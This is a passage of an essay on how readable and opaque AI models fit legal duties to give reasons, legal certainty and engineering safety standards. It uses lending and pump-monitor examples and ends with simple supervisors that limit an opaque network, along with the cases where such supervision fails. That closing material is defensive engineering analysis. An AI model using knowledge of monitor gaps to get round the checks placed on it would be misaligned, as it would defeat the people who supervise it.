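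Published reasons let people plan despite these departures. After *Merritt*, a lawyer can tell a separated couple that their written agreement will probably hold, even if it concerns a boat instead of a house, because the judges explained which difference mattered. A frozen neural network gives identical applications identical answers, but its past decisions are of little use as precedent because they don't come with reasons. If it accepts a nurse with savings of €20,000 and refuses a builder with €19,000, the next applicant can't tell whether the savings, the job or something else made the difference.

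A readable model has the opposite weakness if its owner keeps retraining it. Suppose a bank replaces a decision tree that classifies 94% of applicants correctly with a new tree that is equally accurate. If the two trees make their mistakes on different people, the change reverses 12% of the bank's decisions with no gain in accuracy. This could realistically happen in noisy problems such as lending, where many different models fit the data about equally well.

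A bank using either a tree or a network could imitate precedent more closely by keeping a file of decided cases and running every new version of its model on them. A member of staff would have to approve each reversal and record a reason. With 10,000 cases on file, the new tree could require up to 1,200 reasons, so the bank would probably look for a version closer to the old one.

The bank could also publish a calculator that runs the current model on the details a visitor enters, and promise not to change the model for a year. A family could then find out whether it would get a mortgage and, if not, how much more it needed to save. This would give the family most of the predictability Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for, even if nobody understood the model. But the family still couldn't argue that the rule was bad, because it wouldn't know the rule.

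### Legal certainty and Fuller's eight requirements

Precedent is mainly a principle in common-law systems, such as England's and the United States'. European courts more often refer to legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to foresee how the law will apply to them. In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a rule counts as law only if people can foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, if necessary with advice. The court added that complete certainty would make the law too rigid.

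The legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out a more complete test in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He drew eight requirements for law from a story about a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The requirements don't all favour the same kind of model. The table applies them to two models that a lender might use.

| Requirement | Published tree, retrained every night | Published network, frozen |
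|---|---|---|
| There are general rules | Yes | Yes |
| People can find out what they are | Yes, each morning | Only as a list of weights |
| They don't apply to the past | Only if the lender uses the version in force when someone applied | Yes, for applications made after publication |
| They are clear | Yes | No |
| They don't contradict each other | Yes | Yes |
| People can comply with them | Depends on the inputs | Depends on the inputs |
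| They stay fairly constant | No | Yes |
| Officials apply them as announced | Yes, if staff don't override the tree | Yes, if staff don't override the network |

The network fails on clarity, and the tree fails on constancy. A small tree that the lender changes once a year, after giving notice, could do well on all eight principles. Even then, people can't comply with a rule about their age or birthplace, however clearly the lender states it.

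Fuller thought that governing by rules treats people as capable of understanding and following them. Much of the argument for his requirements depends on this, so it is weaker when a decision is about something that can't follow rules. For example, a borrower who reads a published lending rule can save more money to meet it, but a pump can't adjust its temperature in response to a rule.

### Santos-Lang's case for changing norms

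Later summaries of this debate present Christopher Santos-Lang, a writer on machine ethics, as the opponent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In these accounts, Santos-Lang prefers neural networks and genetic algorithms because society must be free to revise its norms, and because imperfect conformity to those norms makes people harder than machines for criminal hackers to exploit. Santos-Lang's later texts contain versions of both ideas, but Santos-Lang argues there for a mixture of different machines rather than for neural networks over decision trees.

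*Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (Santos-Lang, 2014) sorts machines by how they evaluate their options. The four type names come from that article, and the weaknesses in the table come from its list of paradoxes.

| Type | How it decides | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | By fixed, objective rules | A calculator | The best rules ask for things, such as love and exploration, that go beyond following rules |
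| Negotiator | By switching to whatever has scored best so far | A program that learns to trade for profit | Pursuing a measurable reward tends to backfire |
| Relational | By responding most to its nearest neighbours in a network | A cell in a grid that lives or dies according to the cells around it | The best role models don't just imitate role models |
| Gadfly | By generating random alternatives | The part of an evolutionary search that mutates candidates | A true deviant will eventually deviate from deviance |

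A system's type depends on the process in control at the highest level, not on whether it uses a decision tree or a neural network. A tree with fixed limits is institutional, and a frozen network arguably is too. Either becomes a negotiator if a bank lets it retrain itself to maximise profit. The 2014 article's main example is a trading program that keeps a set of rules, mutates them at random, tests both versions in simulated trading and discards the less profitable one. The rules could stay short enough to read as they change. So even if Santos-Lang is right about the value of learning and random variation, a designer can use both without giving up readability.

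In a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), Santos-Lang argues that reformers can improve on inherited norms, either because nobody has found perfect norms yet or because good ones have decayed, and that a machine that takes its norms on faith can't take part in such reforms. In support, Santos-Lang quotes religious and philosophical texts from several cultures about the expected arrival of new prophets or teachers, and says that reform usually benefits the economy. But the two works cited for the economic claim are about technological innovation, and don't show that a society gains when its machines revise its moral or legal rules.

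A medical example in the same chapter is more persuasive. HEDIS, an American quality standard, pushed doctors to apply standardised rules when choosing treatments. Programs that calculated a plan for each patient then produced better health outcomes, according to research Santos-Lang cites, but the standard hindered their use. The body responsible for HEDIS developed an alternative measure that would allow personalised treatment. The example shows that a rigid norm can do harm, and that people can change one openly after looking at evidence, roughly as a court does when it overrules an old decision.

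Stare decisis requires judges to follow precedent only when possible, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky can accept that norms must change. The practical disagreement is about who changes them. When a bank retrains a network on last month's loans, a strike at a local factory may shift the network's rule, perhaps without anyone at the bank noticing. If the rule is readable, the bank's staff can see it, argue about it and amend it, so the need for reform seems to count in favour of readability.

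*Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), a post introducing a new version of Santos-Lang's 2002 paper of the same name, compares learning machines to children. It concludes that we have no more reason for pessimism about the machines' future morals than about those of our own children. Parents accept that their children will grow up to reject some of their norms. But each child makes only their own decisions, and must train and pass an examination before running a refinery. A bank's model, by contrast, may decide on every application in the country from its first day.

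### Variety as a defence against manipulation

Santos-Lang's argument about manipulation starts from Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which most people followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed was a dangerous electric shock. According to the chapter in van Rysewyk and Pontier, 34% to 39% of people refused in repeated versions of the experiment, and this minority may protect the rest of society from malicious manipulation. In the 2014 article, Santos-Lang compares differences in how people evaluate their options with differences in blood type, which enable a population to survive more kinds of plague.

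This might matter for machines. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if three clerks all obey an improper order, and each clerk has a 37% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the fraud succeeds about 25% of the time. If the bank replaces the clerks with three copies of one program, the copies either all obey or all refuse, and a fraudster who finds an order that works can use it again at every branch. Santos-Lang therefore warns against mass-producing software modelled on a single individual.

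This is a good argument against using copies of one model, but copies of a neural network are as vulnerable as copies of a decision tree. A bank could get variety by using several readable models with different inputs. Also, a mixture of models is not guaranteed to fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs showed.

Most of the evidence that mixed teams do better comes from other kinds of work. Santos-Lang reports that engineering teams with diverse personalities won design competitions about three times as often, but designing something new is a different task from spotting fraud. Santos-Lang's questionnaire found people of all four types among American internet users, which suggests that human societies are mixed but does not show which mixture would suit a bank. The chapter warns against trying to calculate an ideal mixture. American officials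 once tried to protect forests by suppressing every fire, which left so many medium-sized trees that later fires killed even the tallest ones.

Variety can also be unfair. If a bank divides its applications among four models, two people with the same finances may get different answers. Courts of appeal exist partly to remove such differences between judges. Santos-Lang replies, also from the law, that the inevitable disagreement between plaintiff and defendant helps a court find the truth and doesn't mean that nobody can know it. On this view, the bank should run every application through all four models and have a person review those that get conflicting answers. That would treat applicants alike, though it would cost more.

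### Whether readable rules are easier to game

People can exploit a rule more easily if they know what it is. Suppose a lender announces that it approves anyone with more than €5,000 in the bank on the day they apply. An applicant with €1,000 can borrow €4,500 from a cousin for a week to qualify. If the lender instead requires 24 months without a missed payment, the main way to meet the rule is to make the payments. Publishing this rule does no harm and may encourage people to pay on time. How easily people can game a readable rule depends largely on whether they can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure.

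Keeping a bad rule secret doesn't protect it for long. If a lender's hidden savings limit is between €0 and €10,240, an applicant who can resubmit an online form can find it to within €10 in ten attempts by halving the range each time. Cryptographers have assumed since the 19th century that an attacker will eventually learn how a cipher works, so they keep only the key secret, but a lending rule has no equivalent of a key.

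Opaque models also have weaknesses, and their owners may not know about them. The flaw that lets a pistol past Bostrom and Yudkowsky's luggage scanner would be unintentional, and nobody could find it by reading the weights. Readable rules probably do help casual cheats more than opaque models do, but a determined attacker can study either kind by trial and error. The lender at least has a better chance of seeing the weakness in a readable rule before someone uses it.

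### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The legal case for transparency rests on duties to give reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an applicant whom every bank refuses despite a seemingly excellent application, and who can't find out why, even in principle. The reason might be that the applicant's first name is common among people who default. A stated reason would let the applicant correct a mistake, challenge a bad rule or at least stop wasting time on applications.

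Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants in the United States to a statement of the specific reasons, in an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the act, normally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to send a decision. The lender must either state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

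The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing which reasons to give for denying credit. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. In this invented example, an applicant needs 70 points to pass.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Time in present job | 5 | 15 | 10 |
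| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 72 | 17 |

The lender would give time in present job as the main reason, followed by payment history. Because the model sums its factors, the shortfalls add up exactly to the difference in the totals.

A model's score is harder to divide among its inputs when the model combines them. For example, the network that monitors the pump gives a score of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.6 and a vibration of 0.8. Setting the vibration to zero lowers the score by 0.8, and setting the temperature to zero instead lowers it by 0.9. The two effects add up to 1.7, almost twice the score, because most of the score depends on temperature and vibration together. Someone has to decide how to split that shared part between the two inputs, and the main reason given for the score may depend on the method used.

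In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders may use post-hoc explanations but must make sure they are accurate, which the bureau noted may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on a sample form when the true reason is something else.

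The bureau can withdraw guidance of this kind quickly. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Lenders must give applicants reasons with or without the circulars, because the duty comes from the act and the regulation. Neither bans neural networks. A lender can use any model if it can accurately state the main reasons for its decisions, which makes an additive model the easier choice.

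The notices also contain less information than one might expect. According to the commentary, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. And if a notice listed an applicant's address as a reason, the applicant could not tell from it that the address served as a proxy for race. To detect that, an auditor would need to see the model or compare many decisions.

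### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

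In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check had rated her credit as inadequate. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, and it withheld information that it regarded as a trade secret.

The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or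 court, which decides how much the person may see.

An organisation does not need a readable model to give the kind of explanation the court suggested. For the pump at a temperature of 0.6 and a vibration of 0.8, the network's owner could report that the pump would have kept running at a vibration of 0.55 or less. Anyone who can run the network can find that figure by trying different vibration values. But a company that published all the weights of a large network and nothing else would fail the court's test. The ruling therefore concerns the explanation a person receives and leaves the choice of method open.

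Human intervention may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that an official who overrides an AI system will be blamed if the override goes wrong, and so has good reason to leave the system's decision alone. A right to human review is more useful if the reviewer can see why the system decided as it did.

### The French ruling on algorithms that revise their own rules

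France's Constitutional Council went further in a decision of 12 June 2018 (2018-765 DC). It upheld a law that allowed public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, because the law contained safeguards. An authority has to tell people that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If secrecy prevents this explanation, the authority can't rely on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals, a human has to reconsider the case.

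The council then added its own condition that the authority must understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated the person concerned. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's supervision and approval.

This ruling forbids a way of updating a model rather than a family of models. It rules out a decision tree that retrains itself every night and puts the new version into effect without anyone's approval, but not a frozen network as such, although an authority might struggle to explain a large one in the detail required. Of the rulings discussed here, it comes closest to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted from precedent, because it makes a person responsible for every change in the rules.

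### Loomis and the Houston teachers

American courts have reached different results on scores calculated by secret methods. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. The trial judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because the company that made COMPAS kept secret how it weighed its factors and he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

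The court rejected this argument. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It held that judges may consider such a score, but that the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The report containing it must also warn judges about the score's limits, including the secrecy of the method. The court did not forbid secret models or require anyone to explain them.

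In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed teachers' due process claim against their school district to go to trial. The district rated teachers partly by a program called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and aimed to dismiss those with low ratings. The software company SAS treated the program's code as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. They could lose their jobs because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and they had no meaningful way to discover it. The district was also reluctant to correct a mistake in one score, because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores.

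The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. If secret scores prevent a fair procedure, the remedy is for the district to stop using them this way, and SAS can keep its code secret. On the separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, the judge ruled for the district, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. The parties settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers can't verify.

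The results probably differed partly because the scores played different roles. The Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several, whereas a low EVAAS score could be enough for a teacher to lose their job. Neither case was about neural networks, and disclosure might have solved much of the problem. If the owner of a large network disclosed all its weights, a teacher still couldn't check the score by hand, but an expert with the same data could rerun the network and find a data-entry mistake.

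### Which norms apply to machinery

In physical safety, the duty to give reasons makes most sense as a duty to explain a system's design to a competent assessor before anyone switches the machine on. A pump monitor makes decisions about equipment, rather than about a person who is owed reasons. The worker beside the pump has an interest in the monitor's design, but explaining each decision afterwards would do little to protect anyone from injury. If a press crushes someone's hand, a later explanation may prevent the next accident, but it is too late to help that person avoid injury. Investigators, the injured person and the courts will also want reasons after an accident, so the plant should keep the sensor readings and the exact version of the model that was running.

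A pump maker can do this in confidence, much as the company in the Austrian case had to show its disputed information to a regulator or court. If the maker refuses, the plant can sensibly follow the approach in the Houston ruling, letting the maker keep its secret and buying another monitor.

People need predictability to plan their work around machines, just as they need it to plan under the law. A mechanic who reaches into a pump plans each movement on the assumption that it won't start, and drivers plan in a similar way around a driverless car. Both need to know what the machine will do in the situations they are likely to meet, and to hear about changes in advance. Fuller's requirements that rules be public, clear and fairly constant make sense here because the people around the machine can understand rules and act on them.

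Brandeis's preference for a settled rule over the right one doesn't apply to safety limits. If an engineer discovers that bearing grease breaks down at 0.65, the plant should lower its limit from 0.7 as soon as it has checked the correction, and tell the operators. Familiarity isn't a good enough reason to keep the old limit, because nobody has signed contracts that rely on it.

The French rule against unsupervised revision applies particularly well to safety-critical systems, though for a different reason. The council wanted officials to be able to explain each decision to the person it affected. Engineers need to approve each change because a test record or a proof applies only to the version they examined. If a monitor rewrites its own rules, its earlier tests and proofs may no longer apply.

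Santos-Lang's argument for variety also applies, and for machinery it doesn't raise the problem of treating applicants alike. A plant could install both the decision tree and the network from the pump example and stop the pump if either one signals a shutdown. The pair would stop both the steady pump at 0.72, which the network leaves running, and the warm, shaking pump, which the tree leaves running. Using both would also cause more shutdowns. If readings were spread evenly over the whole scale, the tree would stop 37% of pumps, the network 38.5% and the pair 46%.

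Concern about discrimination applies in part to safety-critical systems. A camera that detects hands inside a press isn't used to judge people, but if it detects pale hands more reliably than dark ones, it protects some workers less than others. Researchers have found a similar problem in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. The devices overestimate it more often in Black patients than in white patients, which can hide a dangerous shortage. Reading the weights of the camera's model would be unlikely to reveal such a fault, so the manufacturer would have to test the camera on workers with different skin colours and compare how often it misses hands in each group.

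## What engineering safety standards require

A manufacturer that has tested its press camera on many different hands must still convince an assessor that the software is safe enough to use. Engineers had a procedure for this long before anyone proposed a neural network for the job, and it assumes that people can read the program. They write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, have other people review the requirements and the code, and measure how much of the code their tests have run.

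IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, sets out such a procedure for industry in general. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, does the same for aircraft software. Instead of SILs, it uses five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident to Level E for software with no effect on safety.

### From a written requirement to a tested line

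The pump's decision tree is small enough to show every step.

| Requirement | Code | Test (t, v) | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump if its temperature is above 0.7 | If t > 0.7, stop | 0.80, 0.20 | Stop |
| Stop the pump if its vibration is above 0.9 | Otherwise, if v > 0.9, stop | 0.50, 0.95 | Stop |
| Keep it running in all other cases | Otherwise, keep running | 0.50, 0.20 | Keep running |

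An assessor who traces each requirement to the code may find one that nobody has implemented. Tracing the code back to the requirements may also reveal a line that serves no requirement, such as a shortcut that a programmer forgot to remove after testing. The European railway software standard EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), published by the European committee for electrical standards, CENELEC, makes tracing mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 and highly recommends it at SIL 1 and 2.

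Engineers then measure test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage checks whether each decision went both ways. DO-178C requires statement coverage at Level C and adds decision coverage, which is much the same as branch coverage, at Level B. At Level A the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a programmer writes the tree as one line, "stop if t > 0.7 or v > 0.9". The first and third tests differ only in temperature, the second and third differ only in vibration, and the results differ within each pair. The three tests therefore satisfy even the Level A rule. IEC 61508-3 lists the same kinds of coverage and recommends the stricter ones more strongly as the SIL rises.

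Full coverage doesn't prove the code is right. If the programmer typed 0.75 instead of 0.7, all three tests would still pass. At all four SILs, CENELEC therefore highly recommends tests on either side of every limit. A test at 0.71 would expose the mistake, and the tester knows to try 0.71 because the requirement contains the figure 0.7.

### Where a trained network stops fitting

Engineers can still write requirements for the pump monitor as a whole, but they can't trace each one to the part of the network that fulfils it. The requirement "stop the pump if its temperature is above 0.7", for example, would trace to all the weights at once.

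According to the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data and error measure takes the place of a written specification in machine learning. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged. Engineers also can't separate one protection from another in a trained network. In ordinary software, they can add a rule for hot pumps and test that rule. If they instead add 500 records of hot pumps to a network's training data, they can't be sure that the network has learned the intended rule, and retraining may also change how it responds to vibration.

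Coverage fails in a less obvious way, because tests can run all of the code without detecting a wrong weight. The pump network computes h1 = max(0, t + v − 1) and h2 = max(0, t − 0.5), then stops the pump if 2·h1 + h2 is above 0.4. Two tests can run every line and take every branch. In one, both units are above zero and the pump stops. In the other, both are at zero and it keeps running. If training had given h2 a weight of 0 instead of 1, the same two tests could still pass with full coverage, even though the pump would keep running at t = 1 and v = 0, where the original network stops it.

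| t | v | Intended network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90, stop | 0.80, stop |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0, keep running | 0, keep running |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.45, stop | 0, keep running |

The faulty network passes both tests with 100% branch coverage, although it would let a very hot pump burn out if the pump wasn't shaking. The fault is in a number, and a coverage tool checks only which instructions ran. This problem is worse in larger networks. The program is typically the same short loop of multiplications and additions whether the network has ten weights or a billion, so running the loop a few times covers all the code.

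Testing every path through the program would come closer to testing a network's behaviour, because each combination of active and inactive units is in effect a different path. CENELEC accepts path coverage at SIL 3 and 4 but notes that testing all paths is normally infeasible even for ordinary code. Even a modest-sized network has far too many combinations to test.

The software around the network causes no such difficulty. CENELEC regards the training program, and the program that runs the finished network, as ordinary software that developers can write to the standard. It sees four unsolved problems with the trained result:

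- The training data must be complete enough that an unrepresented situation is very unlikely to occur.
- Engineers can't see the structure of the trained software, so they can't tell what their tests have covered.
- Nobody has specified in advance how the network should behave in cases between the examples, so it is hard to check that it has learned the right function.
- Tiny changes to an input can change the output completely.

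In 2023 CENELEC wrote that it could not yet be confident of solving any of these problems, even with techniques then under development. For small networks, that now looks too pessimistic about the second and fourth problems, which verification programs can often handle. The first and third remain because someone has to decide what to prove.

### What IEC 61508 and EN 50716 advise about AI

IEC 61508-3 includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at higher levels. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the usual summary, which reports these grades correctly but applies them to AI in general. *AI at work* (2021) follows the narrower wording of the table and describes the entry as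 advice about using AI to correct errors. The entry may not strictly apply to a network that decides whether to stop a pump, because that is a different task.

The reasons behind the entry do apply. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), AI may make it harder to achieve several properties that IEC 61508-3 requires of software, including correctness, freedom from design faults, testability, "simplicity and understandability" and "predictability of behaviour". Transparency and predictability are therefore already criteria in the basic standard for functional safety, and an assessor could raise them against any network in a safety function. Yet according to *AI at work*, Part 7 of IEC 61508, which describes the techniques, presents AI as a very efficient way to predict and control faults.

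The railway standard has a broader entry and a stricter grade.

| Standard and entry | Below SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010), AI for fault correction | No entry | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| EN 50716 (2023), AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128, which also accepted AI only below SIL 1, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Developers could keep using EN 50128 until 30 October 2026, the withdrawal date given in the Austrian edition of EN 50716, CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023).

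"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under EN 50716, a developer who uses such a technique must record the reasons in the quality plan, and the assessor may accept them. TR 5469 states that some international standards do explicitly forbid AI, but it does not name them. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* says that DO-178C and the nuclear standard IEC 60880 ban it at high integrity levels. DO-178C has no rule against AI by name, but its objectives for tracing and coverage would be hard to meet with a large network, so it is closer to a ban in effect than in wording.

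A railway engineer might also object that the models make too many mistakes. On the Copenhagen Metro, the function that controls train speed has SIL 4 and the doors have SIL 3. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says railways don't use AI in such functions because developers of AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far below what these levels require. A model that made one decision per second with 99% accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour, while a SIL 3 function may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many mistakes don't make the safety function fail. A system that misses an obstacle in one camera image may detect it in the next. The gap is still very large, and a readable model with the same accuracy would have it too.

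A pump maker with a small tree can avoid most of these difficulties by treating the tree as a draft. Engineers compare its two limits with the data on bearing grease, write the correct limits down as requirements, and program them in the usual way. TR 5469 mentions this route of extracting knowledge from a model and rebuilding it as traditional software. The railway standard highly recommends decision tables for writing requirements at SIL 3 and 4, and a small tree is easy to turn into one. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a plan to clarify that the table containing the AI entry is mainly about the design of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. People can therefore turn a readable model into software that the standards already cover, which is a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

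### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

For models that people can't rewrite in this way, TR 5469 offers an example classification scheme. The scheme classifies AI by what it does in the system, which determines its usage level, and by how far existing safety standards can cover it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
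| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically, as with some diagnostic tools |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can then make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that can't |
| C | Outside the safety function, but may affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

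The technology class depends on which methods are available for making the AI safe. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI with existing safety standards. In Class II, these standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety properties. In Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. The following advice depends on both the level and the class.

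| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing principles plus additional requirements | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

A footnote restricts learning at levels A1 to C to the development phase. The AI may continue to learn in use only at level D. A monitor that retrained itself while protecting a pump would therefore fall outside the scheme, even if it were a decision tree that anyone could read.

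TR 5469 doesn't assign decision trees or evolved designs to a class, so a designer has to classify them using its definitions. The pump examples might be classified as follows.

| Design | Level | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree that stops the pump, once engineers have checked its limits | A1 | I |
| Network with two units that stops the pump | A1 | I, if engineers analyse it completely |
| Network with thousands of units that stops the pump | A1 | II if they can find enough other evidence, otherwise III |
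| Evolutionary search that chooses the tree's two limits | B1 | I |
| Thompson's evolved circuit, if someone used it to stop the pump | A1 | III |
| Large network that sets the pump's speed, with a separate thermal switch | C | II or III |
| Network on a separate computer that orders spare parts | D | Any |

The class depends on what people can check, so two networks, or two evolved designs, can belong to different classes. TR 5469 supports this reading, since it puts models whose parameters engineers set by hand in Class I. It allows the same for some learned models that people have analysed and verified after training, and contrasts these with models too complex to analyse, which it says neural networks often are.

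The boundary between Classes II and III is harder to apply. TR 5469 works through two examples, a neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images and another that estimates distances so that a warehouse robot can stop in time. It puts both at level A1 and in Class II, because developers can list methods for each desired property. For the car, the methods include specifying which road types and weather the images must show, having two people label each image, and having a third person check a random 10%. Careful labelling will probably make the network better, but it doesn't show how often the network will miss a pedestrian. A developer could therefore reach Class II by naming a method for every property, without strong evidence that the methods are sufficient.

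### Explainability and predictability in TR 5469

TR 5469 states that a high level of explainability protects against unpredictable behaviour but sometimes lowers performance. It attributes the loss to current explanation techniques, which can keep explanations reasonably short only if the model contains limited information. It gives no figures, so it adds little to the evidence from direct comparisons of models. The protection has limits too, since TR 5469 warns that a clear and coherent explanation may be inaccurate or incomplete, and that too much information can confuse people, as in the apartment-price experiments.

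It warns that in real applications even decision trees "quickly reach a complexity that defies understanding". It suggests methods that search for a better small tree or condense a large collection of trees into one.

TR 5469 has a clause headed "Non-predictable nature", which covers how people often describe AI outputs as unpredictable or probabilistic even though the algorithm is deterministic. The outputs are repeatable but hard for people to predict. TR 5469 treats explainable AI as a future solution and recommends systematic testing and verification in the meantime. This is reasonable for a neural network that processes camera images, but for a small monitor, an engineer may already be able to choose a model that needs no separate explanation.

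Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one and judges whether they work for AI. Most do, at least for the ordinary code underneath, such as the libraries that multiply the weights. The trained model is the usual exception:

- Tracing is difficult when nobody can define the requirement fully. "Detect all pedestrians" has to include a person in a wheelchair, and nobody can list every such case.
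- Code coverage is possible, but covering the range of inputs may not be.
- Formal proof works for some parts but hardly ever for a whole AI application.
- Limits on complexity should count units, connections and layers instead of lines of code.

The annex covers only Class I technology, where guidance is least needed. It also calls stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory between one input and the next, inappropriate for AI. That seems wrong for simple models such as the frozen pump network, which has no such memory.

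### A simple function that limits an opaque one

Engineers may not need to verify a network fully if something simpler prevents it from doing harm. Suppose a network sets the speed of a pump, from 0% to 100%, to save energy while keeping a tank full. A supervisor sits between the network and the motor. It works like this:

1. Engineers define the safe region. Here the temperature t must not go above 0.7.
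2. They write a short program that calculates the highest permitted speed. It allows 100% up to a temperature of 0.5, then reduces the limit steadily to 0% at 0.7.
3. They develop this program with the full procedure of requirements, tracing, review and coverage, and give it its own thermometer and computer.
4. The network proposes a speed, say 90%.
5. The supervisor reads a temperature of 0.6 and calculates a limit of 50%.
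6. The motor receives the lower figure, 50%. If the temperature reaches 0.7 or the network stops responding, the supervisor cuts the power.

If the supervisor works, and slowing or stopping the pump is enough to cool it, no mistake the network makes about speed can overheat the pump. Checking this doesn't require understanding the network. The SIL applies to the supervisor, which is as easy to read as the decision tree. CENELEC calls a similar arrangement a safety bag, in which an independent computer checks only whether the main computer's actions are safe, not whether they are correct. It recommends this technique at all four SILs, in the same table that advises against AI.

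TR 5469 describes two further arrangements. In one, a monitor that detects a problem switches from the AI to a simple backup controller or turns the machine off. In the other, several AI components vote.

The limits have to allow for delays. If the pump's temperature keeps rising by 0.04 after the power is off, the supervisor must cut the power at 0.66 to stay within 0.7. For machines with more complicated movements, engineers can use control theory to calculate a set of states from which the machine can't become unsafe. These sets tend to exclude some states that are also safe. TR 5469 warns that a supervisor with limits that are too tight will in effect control the machine, which removes the reason for having the AI. For example, if the supervisor never allowed more than 30% speed, the plant could run the pump at 30% without the network.

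### Where supervision fails

A supervisor needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping a pump is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, as one of Waymo's did. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) concludes that a system with neither a safe backup nor a known safe range needs several AI components whose outputs are combined by a vote. The slides recommend making the components as different as possible, with separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. This should reduce joint failures, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that it won't eliminate them.

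The supervisor must also be able to recognise danger by simple means. Temperature is easy to measure, but if only a neural network can tell a worker's hand from a piece of metal in a camera image, a short program cannot check the network's answer. Sometimes a different sensor solves this. A light curtain stops a press when anything breaks its beams, so it would stop the press for a hand, but also for every piece of metal that passed through. The designer then has to decide whether the extra stops outweigh the benefit of using the camera.

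Another option is to monitor the network's inputs and switch it off when they differ from the training data. Checking that each input is within its training range often isn't enough. Suppose the training records include temperatures and vibrations from 0.2 to 0.9, but no hot pumps that ran smoothly. A pump with a temperature of 0.85 and a vibration of 0.25 passes both checks, although the training data contain nothing similar. TR 5469 notes that simple limits are unlikely to find such gaps when there are many inputs. A network's confidence is a poor guide too, because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

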